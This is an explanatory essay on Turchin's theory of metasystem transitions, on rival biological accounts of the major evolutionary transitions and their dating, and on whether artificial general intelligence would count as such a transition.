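# Metasystem transitions in the evolution of intelligence, and whether artificial general intelligence would be one

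## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

A metasystem transition is the formation of a new level of control over systems or processes that had no such control before. Valentin Turchin, a physicist who worked in cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), introduced the term in *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977). Principia Cybernetica Web, a site devoted to his ideas, describes the major steps of biological and cultural evolution as large-scale metasystem transitions. Biologists have proposed rival accounts of those steps. Some writers now ask whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities, would be the next step.

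The steps are puzzling because most of them came late. Life has existed for at least 4 billion years, and for most of that time nearly all of it was single-celled. Animals with nervous systems have existed for about the last seventh of that time. Language may have existed for three parts in 100,000 of it and writing for about one part in a million, and science as an organised practice is younger still. Bacteria still flourish without nervous systems, language, writing or science.

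### From the first cells to writing

Researchers date the early events using two kinds of evidence, which often give different dates. Fossils and chemical traces show that something had appeared by a certain time, though it may be much older than its first surviving trace. The other kind, the molecular clock, relies on the genes of living organisms. Biologists count the differences between those genes, use fossils of known age to estimate how fast such differences build up, and calculate when the lineages split.

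Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues (2024), in *The nature of the last universal common ancestor*, used a molecular clock to date the organism from which all cells alive today descend. They used genes that had already duplicated before that ancestor lived, so each later split between lineages appears twice in the data, which narrows the error. They estimate that the ancestor lived about 4.2 billion years ago, with a range of 4.09 to 4.33 billion. They also infer that its genome coded for some 2,600 proteins, comparable to that of a modern microbe, and that it lived in an ecosystem with other organisms, so life was already well established by then. Westall (2025), in *What the earliest evidence for life tells us*, finds later evidence in the rocks, with tenuous signs of life at 3.8 to 3.7 billion years ago and abundant ones from 3.5 billion. She also cites a recent study that redated the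 collision that formed the Moon to about 4.36 billion years ago. If both that date and the molecular clock are right, life began very soon after the collision.

Animals, plants and fungi all have eukaryotic cells, which contain a nucleus and other internal compartments. These cells arose when two simpler kinds of microbe merged. Sandin, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental phylogenetics supports a steady diversification of crown eukaryotes*, put the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes at about 1.78 billion years ago, and *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes* puts it at 1.80 to 1.67 billion. The oldest clear fossils, at about 1.75 billion years, fit both estimates. But when Sandin and colleagues included one disputed fossil in their calibration, their estimate moved back to about 2.05 billion. Javaux (2025), in *A diverse Palaeoproterozoic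 microbial ecosystem implies early eukaryogenesis*, reports simple multicellular forms from long before animals, in Australian rocks 1.78 to 1.73 billion years old. Still, microbes dominated most of eukaryotic history.

Researchers disagree more sharply about when animals originated. The oldest certain animal fossils date from 574 million years ago. Lole Durbin, Anttila and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals*, put the origin at 800 to 700 million years ago. Carlisle, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa*, favour the early Ediacaran, which began about 635 million years ago. These estimates depend on a maximum age for animals, which researchers take from rocks that ought to contain animal fossils but do not. Lole Durbin and colleagues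 compared one such deposit, Weng'an in China, with a similar one in Mongolia. The Mongolian rocks also contain no definite animal fossils, even though they formed when animals certainly existed, so the lack of animal fossils at Weng'an is weak evidence that no animals had evolved.

The date of the first nervous systems is therefore uncertain too. *Early animal evolution and the origins of nervous systems* places them in the Ediacaran, roughly 635 to 540 million years ago. *Moving and sensing without input and output* treats the question as open, because molecular clocks imply that animals with nerves lived for tens of millions of years without leaving fossils. Nervous systems may also have evolved more than once.

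Speech leaves no fossils, so Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025) reason from genetics in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*. Every human population has language, and all languages share striking similarities, so the capacity for it should be older than the first lasting split between human populations. Pooling 15 genetic studies, they date that split to about 135,000 years ago, give or take 20,000. Their estimate is the latest date by which the capacity would have arisen. Some researchers think language is far older and that Neanderthals had it too.

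People made lasting signs before they had writing. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* (Bentz and Dutkiewicz, 2026) examines 260 objects from caves in south-western Germany, many of which carry rows of engraved marks. The rows are statistically similar to the earliest proto-cuneiform, the accounting script of ancient Mesopotamia, in measures such as how often a sign repeats, but very unlike modern writing. *Rolling back the origins of writing* (Antiquity, 2024) dates the first proto-cuneiform, from the city of Uruk, to about 3350 to 3000 BC and reports that some of its signs grew out of the seals that officials used to track goods. Proto-cuneiform became full writing only when signs came to stand for sounds. *The Origins of Writing*, from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, illustrates this in English with pictures of an eye, a tin can and a reed, which can spell "I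 can read". Mesopotamian scribes used signs for sounds in this way consistently only after 2600 BC.

| Event | Approximate date | Time since the event above |
|---|---|---|
| Last common ancestor of all living cells | 4.2 billion years ago | |
| Last common ancestor of eukaryotes | 1.8 to 1.7 billion years ago | about 2.4 billion years |
| First animals | 800 to 574 million years ago | about 1 billion years |
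| First nervous systems | perhaps 635 to 540 million years ago | under 300 million years |
| Capacity for language | at least 135,000 years ago | over 500 million years |
| Proto-cuneiform | 5,400 to 5,000 years ago | about 130,000 years or more |

The gaps get shorter overall, though not at every step, and a different choice of events would give different gaps.

### Natural selection

Natural selection is the process by which traits that help organisms reproduce spread through a population. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions, which *Natural Selection*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out. Individuals must vary, some variants must survive and reproduce at higher rates than others, and offspring must tend to resemble their parents, which is called heredity.

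Darwin's illustration was a population of wolves in which long legs help an animal to catch prey. Suppose that one wolf in ten has long legs, that each long-legged wolf leaves three surviving pups where the others leave two, and that pups always take after their parents. The long-legged share rises from 10 percent to about 14 percent in one generation, to 20 percent in two, and to more than 85 percent in ten. This rise depends on all three conditions. If all the wolves had the same legs, there would be no difference to spread. If pups' legs bore no relation to their parents', each generation would start again from the same mixture. If both kinds left equal numbers of pups, the share would stay at 10 percent. Dog breeders get the same result on purpose by choosing which animals mate.

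Meeting the conditions does not guarantee change. For instance, if each of two types does better when it is rare, selection holds the population at a steady mixture. The conditions do not refer to genes, so they are easy to apply to other things. *Evolution at the Origins of Life?* observes that attempts to apply evolutionary theory outside biology often start from a minimal list like Lewontin's, and philosophers have used such lists to ask whether ideas, or the cells of the immune system, evolve in Darwin's sense.

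### Levels, control and models

Levels of organisation are usually levels of parts and wholes. *Levels of Organization in Biology* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a typical series that runs from atoms and molecules through cells, tissues, organs and organisms to groups and the biosphere. A heart, for example, consists of tissues, the tissues of cells, and the cells of molecules. Real bodies don't fit this series exactly, since blood counts as a tissue but much of its water is outside cells.

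The same entry distinguishes levels of composition from levels of control, in which the higher level restricts what the lower one can do. An orchestra has both kinds. It is composed of players, and the conductor controls when they come in without being composed of them. A system can gain one kind of level without gaining the other.

Control here means varying an action or process to bring about a goal, using information about the situation. The standard example is a thermostat, which keeps a house at a chosen temperature even though people open doors and the weather changes (University of Illinois, *ECE 486 Control Systems*). It does this by feedback, which *Introduction to Control* (Bernhardsson, 2020) explains as comparing the actual result with the desired one and acting on the difference. A heater on a timer has no feedback, so it carries out a fixed plan and overheats the room on an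 unexpectedly warm evening.

One controller can also control another. Suppose a household adds a device that lowers the thermostat's target temperature whenever everyone has gone out. The device controls the thermostat, which still controls the heater. Turchin's theory is about steps of broadly this kind.

A simple thermostat reacts only after the room has cooled. A system can do better if it has an internal model, a structure it uses to predict what will happen, including the effects of its own actions. For example, someone who knows a town well and finds the usual street closed can work out another way home before moving. Neuroscientists study a comparable ability in animals that navigate mazes. The Stanford entry on levels describes how the hippocampus, a region of the brain, forms a spatial map, and how researchers trace the ability from behaviour down to the map, then to the electrical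 activity of cells, then to molecules. Prediction is different from control, since a computer model of the weather predicts rain but controls nothing.

### Artificial general intelligence

For decades, AI's successes were narrow. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it could only play chess. An AGI would be able to draft a contract, learn an unfamiliar booking system and help settle a dispute with a supplier, as a good colleague can. In *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, Bergmann and Downie (2024) define AGI as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive abilities across any task. They credit the researcher Ben Goertzel with popularising the term in a 2007 book, at the suggestion of Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind.

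Bergmann and Downie ask which tasks and which people this rough idea refers to. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) finds that the definitions AI companies use leave the same questions open. The comparison could be with the best human at each task, an average human or one picked at random, and it could cover all tasks, most of them or only some.

Definitions of artificial general intelligence vary. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that this phrase does not specify which work counts. Researchers have surveyed experts about machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Another approach uses adapted psychological tests to score AI in ten areas of cognition, including reasoning, memory and perception. Definitions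 also differ on whether the system must be able to act physically. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed making a cup of coffee as a test, which would require a machine to find its way around a kitchen. A system that only reads and writes would fail this test but could still qualify under a definition that covers only cognitive tasks.

The same system can be an AGI under one definition and not under another, which is the central complaint of *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). Its example is a dispute from 2023, when a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. Critics and defenders largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it amounted to general intelligence. Some researchers, including Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, have argued that AGI already exists. Below, AGI means AI that matches or exceeds human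 ability across nearly all cognitive tasks, except where an author defines it differently.

### Three separate questions

Writing about AI as the next great leap tends to run three questions together:

- Are the past leaps, from the first cells to science, events of one kind?
- Would AGI be an event of that kind?
- Would that be good or bad?

Within a single paragraph, Principia Cybernetica Web's *Metasystem Transition Theory* reconstructs all of history since the Big Bang as a sequence of metasystem transitions, extends the sequence to glimpse the future, and calls for an ethics to guide human action. The site also presents the metasystem transition as an objective measure of evolutionary progress, so its description of what happened is also a judgement of its worth.

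Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. The past leaps might share a pattern that AGI does not fit. Or they might have little in common beyond their importance, and then it would be unclear what it means to call AGI another of them, however much it changed the world. Even if AGI did fit a real pattern, we would still have to ask whether it would be good. When single cells became parts of animal bodies, most cells in each body lost the chance to found a new organism. A biologist can describe that change fully without saying whether people should welcome a similar one for themselves.

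The answer also depends on the definition of "transition". Different authors have defined it by new forms of control, changes in heredity, changes in brain architecture, or jumps in the speed of change. AI could meet some of these definitions but not others. For example, a system that ran much of the economy but never reproduced could count as a transition in control but not in heredity.

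## Turchin's view: each leap adds a level of control

Valentin Turchin (born 1931) came to evolution from computing. He specialised in information theory and designed Refal, a programming language widely used in the Soviet Union. The historian Loren Graham describes the end of Turchin's Soviet career in a foreword to Turchin's *The Phenomenon of Science*. In 1968 Turchin signed letters protesting against a crackdown on dissidents, and in 1973 he defended the physicist Andrei Sakharov against attacks in the press. His institute demoted him and then, in 1974, dismissed him. A leading Soviet publisher had accepted the book, which has little political content, but dropped it because of what Turchin had done since writing it. Columbia University Press published it in English in 1977, the year Turchin emigrated to the United States.

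Turchin first used the idea of a metasystem transition to analyse the sign systems of science, such as mathematical notation. He later found that he could describe the whole of evolution in the same terms. He accepted Darwin's account of how evolution works and wanted to add an account of what its major steps have in common.

### How a new level forms

In *On the Path Toward the Human Being*, the book's third chapter, Turchin starts from the part of an organism that directs the rest, which he calls the highest controlling device. This part evolved most recently. A transition begins when the device multiplies. Through trial and error, the copies then join into a system under a new part that controls them, and this new part becomes the highest controlling device. The system is a metasystem in relation to the copies inside it.

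The theory is easier to follow through activities than through parts. Each new level controls whatever the old top level did. Turchin writes each step as a short formula, such as "control of movement = irritability", without needing to know exactly how an animal's nerves are arranged.

In the fourth chapter of *The Phenomenon of Science*, Turchin adds that, as a general rule, something fixed by outside conditions before a transition can vary after it, so trial and error can act on it. For example, an animal that cannot learn keeps its inherited responses for life, whereas one that can learn may try several responses to the same event and keep the one that works.

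Turchin's ladder has six steps:

| What comes under control | The new activity | An example from the book |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Movement | An amoeba moving through water |
| Movement | Irritability | A hydra contracting when something pricks it |
| Irritability | Complex reflex | A frog leaping at a small moving object |
| Reflexes | Associating, or learning | A dog salivating at a whistle |
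| Associating | Thinking | A person driving a nail with a bronze bust |
| Thinking | Culture | A scout counting enemies on his fingers |

### From movement to learning

A single cell such as an amoeba absorbs food from its surroundings through its surface. If it doesn't move itself, it can feed only on what comes to it. In *The Initial Stages of Evolution*, Turchin argues that even aimless movement helps, because it brings the cell to fresh food. A sponge stays in place but gains the same advantage by beating tiny hairs that drive water through its body. Plants have much less to gain from moving, because the light they live on reaches them anyway.

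An animal does better still if its movements depend on what is around it. Turchin calls this irritability, or the simple reflex, and his example is the hydra, a small animal with a sac-like body and a ring of tentacles. Its sensory cells connect directly to the cells that work its muscles, so a hydra pricked with a needle squeezes itself into a ball. Its tentacles can wrap around prey without central direction because each point that touches the prey makes the muscles beside it contract.

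The complex reflex arises when other nerve cells come between the senses and the muscles. Turchin shows how much this adds by counting the possible patterns of behaviour. If an animal has three sensors and three muscles, and each sensor can only switch its own muscle on or off, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns. If each muscle can respond to any combination of the three sensors, there are 256 possible rules for each muscle and nearly 17 million patterns for the whole animal. For 100 sensors and 100 muscles, the number of patterns has roughly 10³² digits.

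Most of those patterns would be useless or fatal, and evolution could not have searched through them all. Turchin calculated that if every atom in the visible universe had tested a billion patterns a second for billions of billions of years, they would have covered less than a billionth of the total. He argues that nervous systems instead grew as hierarchies. Evolution found a useful combination of a few cells, copied it, and then tried out combinations of the copies.

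Turchin's main evidence is the frog's eye. In *Hierarchical Structures*, he describes experiments in which Jerome Lettvin and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recorded signals from a frog's optic nerve. The eye has about a million light-sensitive cells, but only half a million cells carry signals to the brain. These cells come in four types, which respond to lasting contrast, small rounded shapes, moving edges and sudden darkening. The eye therefore sorts the scene before the brain receives it. A frog can starve when surrounded by motionless insects, though it will leap at an inedible scrap wiggled on a thread.

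At this stage an animal's actions can also depend on a goal. Turchin imagines a sea creature that thrives at 16°C. One nerve cell signals the water temperature, and another gives a constant signal that stands for 16°C. Like a thermostat, the creature responds to the difference between the two signals. Its shell expands or contracts, so it rises to warmer water or sinks to cooler water.

These reflexes stay the same throughout an animal's life. Learning begins when experience can change them. In Ivan Pavlov's experiments, a dog salivates at food by nature, and if a whistle always accompanies the food, the dog comes to salivate at the whistle alone. Turchin uses the broader term "associating" for forming any such link, whether between two sights or between a situation and the action that suits it. A wolf cub inherits the urge to chase fleeing animals but has to learn how to catch them.

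Associations can also stretch over time, which makes prediction possible. A dog that catches a lump of sugar in the air is acting on where the sugar will be. Turchin calls this a model and explains the term with a story about a siege. Soldiers have placed gunpowder in a tunnel under a fortress wall, with a candle that will burn down and set off the powder. Their commander lights an identical candle in his tent. He gets no news from the tunnel, but he can see from his own candle how much time is left.

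### Thinking as control of associations

An animal that learns still has only the associations its experience has given it. Turchin defines thinking as the ability to form new associations at will. For example, someone who needs to drive a nail and has no hammer may use a bronze bust of Napoleon, though nothing in their experience has connected busts with nails.

Turchin contrasts this with a dog that wants to get over a fence. The dog knows that it can drag a bench about, and it knows how to jump over the fence if someone puts a bench beside it. But unless someone trains it, the dog will not drag the bench to the fence, because it cannot combine the two pieces of knowledge into a plan.

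He then sets out the difference in a small worked example. The letters stand for situations. The animal is in situation A and wants to reach Z, and it knows which situations lead directly to which others:

| From | It is possible to go directly to |
|---|---|
| A | B, C or D |
| B | E or F |
| D | G, H, I or J |
| H | B or C |
| I | B, C or Z |

If Z were among the situations listed beside A, the animal would go there at once. Because Z is not listed there, the animal has no association to act on, and according to Turchin it will either do nothing or try actions in no particular order. Only the path through D and I leads to Z, and every other path comes to a dead end. An animal that chose at random each time would have to pick D from three options, then I from four, then Z from three, a chance of one in 36.

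A person with the same knowledge can imagine taking a step and see what would then be possible. From A, the person could go to B, but B leads only to E and F, and neither leads anywhere on the list. C leads nowhere. D leads to G, H, I and J. G and J lead nowhere, and H leads only back to B and C, but I leads to Z. The person has found the path A to D to I to Z without moving. Working backwards is quicker, since only I leads to Z, only D leads to I, and A leads to D.

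The person started with the same facts as the animal but can also work on the list of facts itself. The person adds new lines that experience did not supply, such as "A to D to I", and discards those that turn out to be useless. This is an example of the general rule, because the environment used to determine every association and now trial and error inside the head can produce new ones.

Turchin places the boundary between apes and humans, though his evidence makes it look like a matter of degree. He reports experiments in which apes stacked one box on another to reach a lure, and split a stick that was too thick to fit into a pipe. He also sees the beginnings of imagination in play, as when a kitten hunts a piece of paper that it knows, from biting it many times, is not prey. To explain the boundary, he proposes that our ancestors' control of associating at some point became strong enough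 to matter for survival, and that selection then improved it. He offers his whole account of thinking as a hypothesis, because so little was known about how the brain thinks.

### Culture as control of thinking

Turchin admits that a cleverer ape would not by itself have changed the world very much. He thinks language made the difference because it lets people model the world outside their brains, as well as communicate. He imagines a scout who watches enemies enter and leave a cave, bending one finger for each man who goes in and straightening one for each who comes out. The scout can keep track in his head if three go in and two come out, but if 25 go in and 13 come out, he needs fingers, pebbles or numerals. His fingers are a model of the cave. Other people can share such models and improve them, so a society can build up a picture of the world that no individual could hold.

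For this reason Turchin describes society as a "super-being" with language as its nervous system. He denies the same status to an ant colony because joining ants together produces no new models of the world, even though ants depend on their colony completely. He calls ant societies a blind alley.

In the book's eighth chapter, Turchin identifies a further transition within culture, when people began to use language to examine language. This transition includes grammar, logic and the habit of asking why one believes something, and he thinks science grew out of it. This is the weakest part of the book. Its evidence comes from old reports about peoples Turchin calls primitive, and he uses those reports to rank living societies on a scale from savagery to civilisation.

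Joslyn (1986), a systems scientist who later worked with Turchin, raised a more general objection to the formula "control of thinking = culture" in a largely admiring review, *The Phenomenon of Science, by Valentin F. Turchin*. A new level is supposed to appear after the things it controls, but human culture probably did not appear after human thought. The two are more likely to have developed together, and other primates may have a rudimentary culture of their own. Turchin could reply that, in his account, a controller starts to form while the parts below it are still few and undeveloped, after which both improve together. That would explain how thought and culture could develop side by side, but it would not answer the objection if culture came first.

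### Why numbers grow after control appears

A new controller can make it worthwhile to have more of the parts it controls. For example, three households can connect their telephones by running a wire between each pair, but 300 households would need 44,850 wires. With a telephone exchange, each household needs only one wire, so it makes sense to connect thousands more. The exchange appears while telephones are still fairly few, and their number grows rapidly afterwards.

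Once a new controller forms, the parts it controls multiply. Turchin calls this the law of branching growth of the penultimate level, meaning the level just below the controller. He reasons that trial and error can find a working arrangement only among a small number of parts, because a large number has too many possible arrangements to search. So the controller has to begin with only a few parts. Once it exists, extra copies of them become useful.

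Joslyn complained that Turchin had barely explained the law. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Branching Growth of the Penultimate Level*, which Turchin wrote with Joslyn and Francis Heylighen in 1993, explains more of the mechanism. More varied parts make a better controller more useful, and a better controller makes it more useful to have varied parts, so each speeds up the other until the system reaches a new balance and change slows down again. One of the paper's examples is the genetic code. Once life could specify proteins by sequences of four chemical units, those sequences grew from short chains to many thousands of units.

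Turchin applies the law to the human brain. He takes the cerebral cortex to be the store of associations and argues that it expanded because our ancestors had begun to control their associations and could use more of them. *From Step to Step* gives the volume of the skull as 800 to 900 cubic centimetres in an early human form and 1,200 to 1,700 in people today. These figures fit the law but do not test it, because skulls cannot show when our ancestors began to form associations at will. The brain might have grown first, for some other reason, and made imagination possible.

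### Tools, engines and computers

Some transitions lead quickly to others of the same kind, which Turchin calls the stairway effect. He pictures a baby at the foot of a giant stone staircase. For years the child cannot climb the first step, but once it has grown enough to do so, it can climb them all.

Turchin's example is toolmaking. Learning to make a tool for working on some material was hard. But someone who has grasped the principle can treat the tool itself as material, make a second tool to improve it, and then a third to improve the second, a process that led to modern industry. The effect depends on a larger system that stays in place and keeps making the next step possible. Turchin calls this an ultrametasystem, and in this case it is human production as a whole.

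Turchin describes the history of technology as a series of metasystem transitions within production. Farming gave people control over plants and animals that they had previously taken as they found them. Smelting extended that control to materials by letting people make substances that nature did not provide. In the eighteenth century, engines took over driving machinery. In his own time, Turchin saw a new level emerging, in which computers controlled the engines. He expected this to change production more than steam had, and wrote that it was giving production "the character of an autonomous, self-controlling system".

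So by Turchin's definition, automation was already a metasystem transition in the 1970s, at least within production. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Metasystem Transition*, by Turchin and Joslyn, describes others in computing. In a mechanical calculator, the highest level carries out arithmetic. A computer that stores its program as data has a second level, the program, which controls the arithmetic. Fortran, an early programming language, added a third level, a translator that turns what the user writes into a program the machine can run. The page adds that the human user need not be mentioned, because the user is always at the top of such a hierarchy.

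### What Turchin expected next

Turchin begins his forecast in the final chapter of *The Phenomenon of Science* with the growth of scientific publishing. By the early 1960s, scientific journals had published about 6 million articles and were adding half a million a year. Scientists didn't have time both to keep up with the literature and to do their own work, and some repeated research that others had already done. He thought the next transition should be scientific control of science itself. Since science had become closely tied to industry and politics, he concluded that this would require scientific control of society as a whole.

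Turchin expected machines to take over much of the work, first storing and sorting information, then carrying out experiments, and then moving on to "independent machine formulation of experiments". He believed this would be possible only if scientists first rewrote their knowledge in a completely formal language. Language models have since avoided that requirement by learning from ordinary text.

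Turchin expected that people would still have work to do as machines took over more of it. In his view, work is creative when it sets up a new level of control, and it stops being creative once someone has found the rules for it. Machines can then do it, and people move up to whatever is still creative. His forecast keeps humans at the top because the boundary between the two kinds of work is "steadily crawling upward". But his definition of creativity does not mention humans, so a machine that could set up new levels of control by itself would also be creative, and the argument for placing people above it would fail.

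Turchin foresaw a larger transition in which people would unite. He had no doubt that nervous systems would one day exchange information directly, and he reasoned that some higher system would then have to control the joined network. He thought individual minds would more likely merge into a new consciousness than continue as before under an outside controller. Later writers developed a related idea called the global brain. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Super- and/or Meta-being(s)* extends the forecast to hybrids of people and machines, in which the border between brain and computer no longer matters.

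Turchin worried that people might settle into a perfectly stable and contented society and stop developing, so he wanted guarantees that no level of control would ever be final. He also thought that humans, like ants, might be unsuitable for any further union. He advised keeping as many different ways of living as possible and never closing off an option for good.

### Whether "control" is too loose

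Turchin finds metasystem transitions almost everywhere, and some of his examples involve little control. He counts the first stone-pointed spear as one because its maker joined a point and a shaft that had been separate, though neither controls the other. He also counts every tool for a new kind of material, since the tool acts on the material. But the carpenter, not the hammer, adjusts the blows to reach a goal, and an engine drives a loom without responding to how the weaving is going. If control means adjusting in response to results, as a thermostat does, then a computer that regulates an engine qualifies but a hammer does not.

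Turchin also assumes that any qualitative change in a system comes from a metasystem transition somewhere within it. Under this assumption, no such change could count as evidence against the theory, because someone who looked hard enough would always find a transition to explain it.

The general rule describes learning and thinking well, since both free an animal from something that used to be fixed, but irritability does nearly the reverse. In Turchin's account, an animal's movements had no connection with its surroundings before irritability, and afterwards they depended on them in a definite way. The rule can still hold if the trial and error takes place over generations, with natural selection acting on different links between sense and movement, but then it means something different for irritability than it does for learning and thinking.

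Joslyn tried to state the idea exactly. His version begins with a set A₀ of at least four subsystems. The transition introduces a new set A₊ of at least two elements, which form a partition of A₀, meaning that every original subsystem belongs to exactly one of the new elements. There must be fewer new elements than old ones. In the smallest case, four subsystems a₁, a₂, a₃ and a₄ become two groups:

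A₊ = {{a₁, a₂}, {a₃, a₄}}

This captures the idea of a new level in a hierarchy but leaves out control. Four socks in two drawers would meet these conditions, even though the drawers only hold the socks and don't control them.

The later definition on Principia Cybernetica Web includes control again. It starts with a system S and some number of copies of it, which may differ slightly. A metasystem transition unites them in a new system, S′, which also contains a mechanism that controls how the copies behave and how new ones are produced. The original system is the scope of the transition, and the number of copies is its scale. The scale can be one, so adding a controller to a single system is enough, as when a household fits its first thermostat. This definition is wider than Joslyn's, which needed at least four subsystems, and Turchin's original description, in which copying was the normal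 first step.

Turchin answers the charge that his theory puts thermostats on a level with human thought by arguing that a transition's importance depends on where it happens. Automatic control of a valve may greatly improve the engine it is part of, but improve the factory that uses the engine only somewhat and the wider economy hardly at all. Turchin describes such lesser transitions as happening "in the provinces". Thinking mattered more because it changed the organism's highest level of control.

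This answers part of the objection. Under the theory, a thermostat and human thought can be examples of one pattern without being equally important. But the theory provides no way to measure importance, which depends on the larger system one is considering. Fortran, for example, was a major step for computing but a negligible one for life on Earth. Counting transitions also does not give the objective measure of evolution that Turchin and Joslyn hoped for, since the number depends on how finely one divides the history. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Reflex* concedes that nerve nets probably developed through a series of transitions, which it combines into one for convenience. In his review, Joslyn had suggested measuring the change with entropy, which reflects how many states are open to a system. That might show how much freedom each transition adds, but he did not carry out the calculation.

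The reply also leaves the meaning of "control" as loose as before, so anyone applying the theory to AI has to choose a sense. In the wide sense, almost any useful software is a metasystem transition, and we learn very little by calling AGI one. In the narrow sense, which the thermostat meets, the new system would have to control some activity that nothing had controlled before. For AGI to belong on the main ladder, that activity would also have to be human thinking or culture, since those are the highest levels Turchin recognises.

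### Brains and societies in one series

Most steps on Turchin's ladder are changes inside a single organism, but the step to culture joins whole organisms together. These look like different kinds of event, and his treatment of many-celled bodies shows the difficulty. Turchin himself draws the obvious parallel between the origin of many-celled bodies and the origin of society, yet he gives many-celled bodies no step on the ladder. He says that their origin changed only structure, because single cells could already respond to their surroundings.

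Turchin consistently reserves the steps of his ladder for new activities, whether one large organism or many joined ones carry them out. He includes human society because shared language made new kinds of model possible, and leaves out ant colonies and the first many-celled bodies because he thinks they did nothing essentially new.

But the next step depended on this structure, because a nerve net needs specialised nerve cells, and those appeared only in bodies with many cells. Turchin says that irritability showed its full capabilities only after cells had joined together. The 1977 book left the emergence of many-celled organisms off the ladder, but by 1993 he and Joslyn had changed the emphasis, and their page calls it "the classic example" of a metasystem transition.

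Heylighen and Campbell (1995), in *Selection of Organization at the Social Level*, went on to ask how far the concept fits societies, and what helps or hinders such transitions. Turchin's model begins with copies of one system, so it fits the cells of an animal body but not the merger of unlike microbes that produced the eukaryotic cell. Sharov (1998), in *Metasystem Transitions in Biology*, therefore added a separate route, in which dissimilar and previously independent organisms combine. He noted that either route succeeds only if cooperation between the parts is stable, so that evolution does not favour parts that stop cooperating. Turchin's formulas do not explain what keeps cooperation stable, which is one of the main questions for biologists who study the major evolutionary transitions.

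## The biologists' view: each leap changes what reproduces or how information is inherited

In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry published *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, the starting point for most later work on the subject. Like Turchin, they asked what the great leaps had in common, but they looked to reproduction and heredity rather than control. They argued that some lineages became more complex through a small number of changes in how living things store information and pass it on.

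### The eight transitions

*Early evolution without a tree of life* lists the transitions in the book:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| Molecules that copy themselves | Groups of such molecules in compartments, the forerunners of cells |
| Separate genes | Genes joined in chromosomes |
| RNA, a relative of DNA, serving as both gene and enzyme | DNA genes and protein enzymes, linked by the genetic code |
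| Simple cells, such as bacteria | Complex (eukaryotic) cells |
| Populations that reproduce without sex | Sexual populations |
| Single-celled organisms | Animals, plants and fungi |
| Solitary animals | Colonies, such as those of ants |
| Primate societies | Human societies with language |

Three features recur in the list. One is that units that once reproduced alone can no longer do so. *Evolutionary Connectionism* (Watson, Mills and colleagues, 2015) quotes the book's statement that such units "can replicate only as part of a larger whole". A liver cell, for example, can divide within the body but cannot leave it and start its own lineage.

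Another is division of labour. Before the genetic code, RNA had to both store information and speed up chemical reactions, and these jobs conflicted. A larger chemical alphabet would have made RNA a better enzyme but harder to copy accurately. Proteins, which later took over the chemical work, could vary hugely in form because nothing had to copy them directly.

The remaining feature is a new way of storing and passing on information. New systems of inheritance tend to start with only a few types that can be passed on. Later they may become what Maynard Smith and Szathmáry call unlimited, with far more possible types than there will ever be individuals. A stretch of DNA only 100 units long has 4¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, a number with 61 digits. Language is also unlimited, since people can always form and repeat a new sentence.

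### How two microbes became a complex cell

The complex cell shows all three features. It began with two microbes that could each live alone. The host was probably an archaeon, a single-celled organism that resembles a bacterium but belongs to a separate branch of life. The other microbe was a bacterium that ended up inside the host. The bacterium's descendants are the mitochondria, the compartments that supply most of a complex cell's energy.

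A free-living bacterium can divide whenever conditions allow, but a mitochondrion cannot live outside its host cell, so it reaches the next generation only if that cell reproduces. The host's dependence is less strict, since a few lineages have lost their mitochondria. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, notes that every known complex cell either has mitochondria or descends from cells that had them.

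The partners also divided the work. Mitochondria specialised in supplying energy, which gave the cell more energy per gene and so let it evolve more genes. A second division arose between the nucleus, which holds most of the genes and makes RNA copies of them, and the rest of the cell, which uses those copies to build proteins. Bacteria do both jobs in the same space.

Inheritance changed just as much. A complex cell inherits genes from two unrelated ancestors, and the mitochondria still contain some of the bacterium's DNA. Szathmáry thinks that stretches of DNA called introns also spread from the mitochondria into the host's genes. An intron interrupts a gene, so the cell has to cut it out of the RNA copy before building the protein. The nucleus keeps unfinished copies away from the machinery that makes proteins, which gives the cell time to remove the introns.

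Biologists disagree about whether the ability to swallow other cells evolved before or after mitochondria. One view is that the host could already swallow other cells, and took in the bacterium without digesting it. The other is that mitochondria came first, because only a cell with their extra energy could have evolved such a complicated ability. Szathmáry doubts the energy argument. The largest bacterial genomes have about 10,000 genes, as many as some complex cells, so a host without mitochondria might have had enough genes. But he concedes that the evidence from family trees is inconclusive and that the picture has become more obscure since 1995.

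### Why the parts do not break up the whole

A merger of this kind could easily fail. Suppose a cell contains 100 mitochondria, and a mutation makes one of them useless to the cell but lets it leave twice as many copies as the others in each round of copying. After ten rounds, its descendants make up about 91 percent of the total, and the cell is starving. Selection among cells opposes this, since starving cells leave few descendants, but it may act too slowly to save the merger.

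The same problem would have arisen among the first genes. Genes that helped to copy their neighbours would have lost out to parasitic genes that benefited from this help without providing any. In the 1980s, Szathmáry and a colleague proposed a solution called the stochastic corrector model. It assumes that a primitive cell needs two kinds of gene, one of which copies itself faster. Left alone, the fast kind would crowd out the slow kind. But when a cell divides, its genes are split at random between the two halves, which keeps producing a few cells with a good balance of both kinds.

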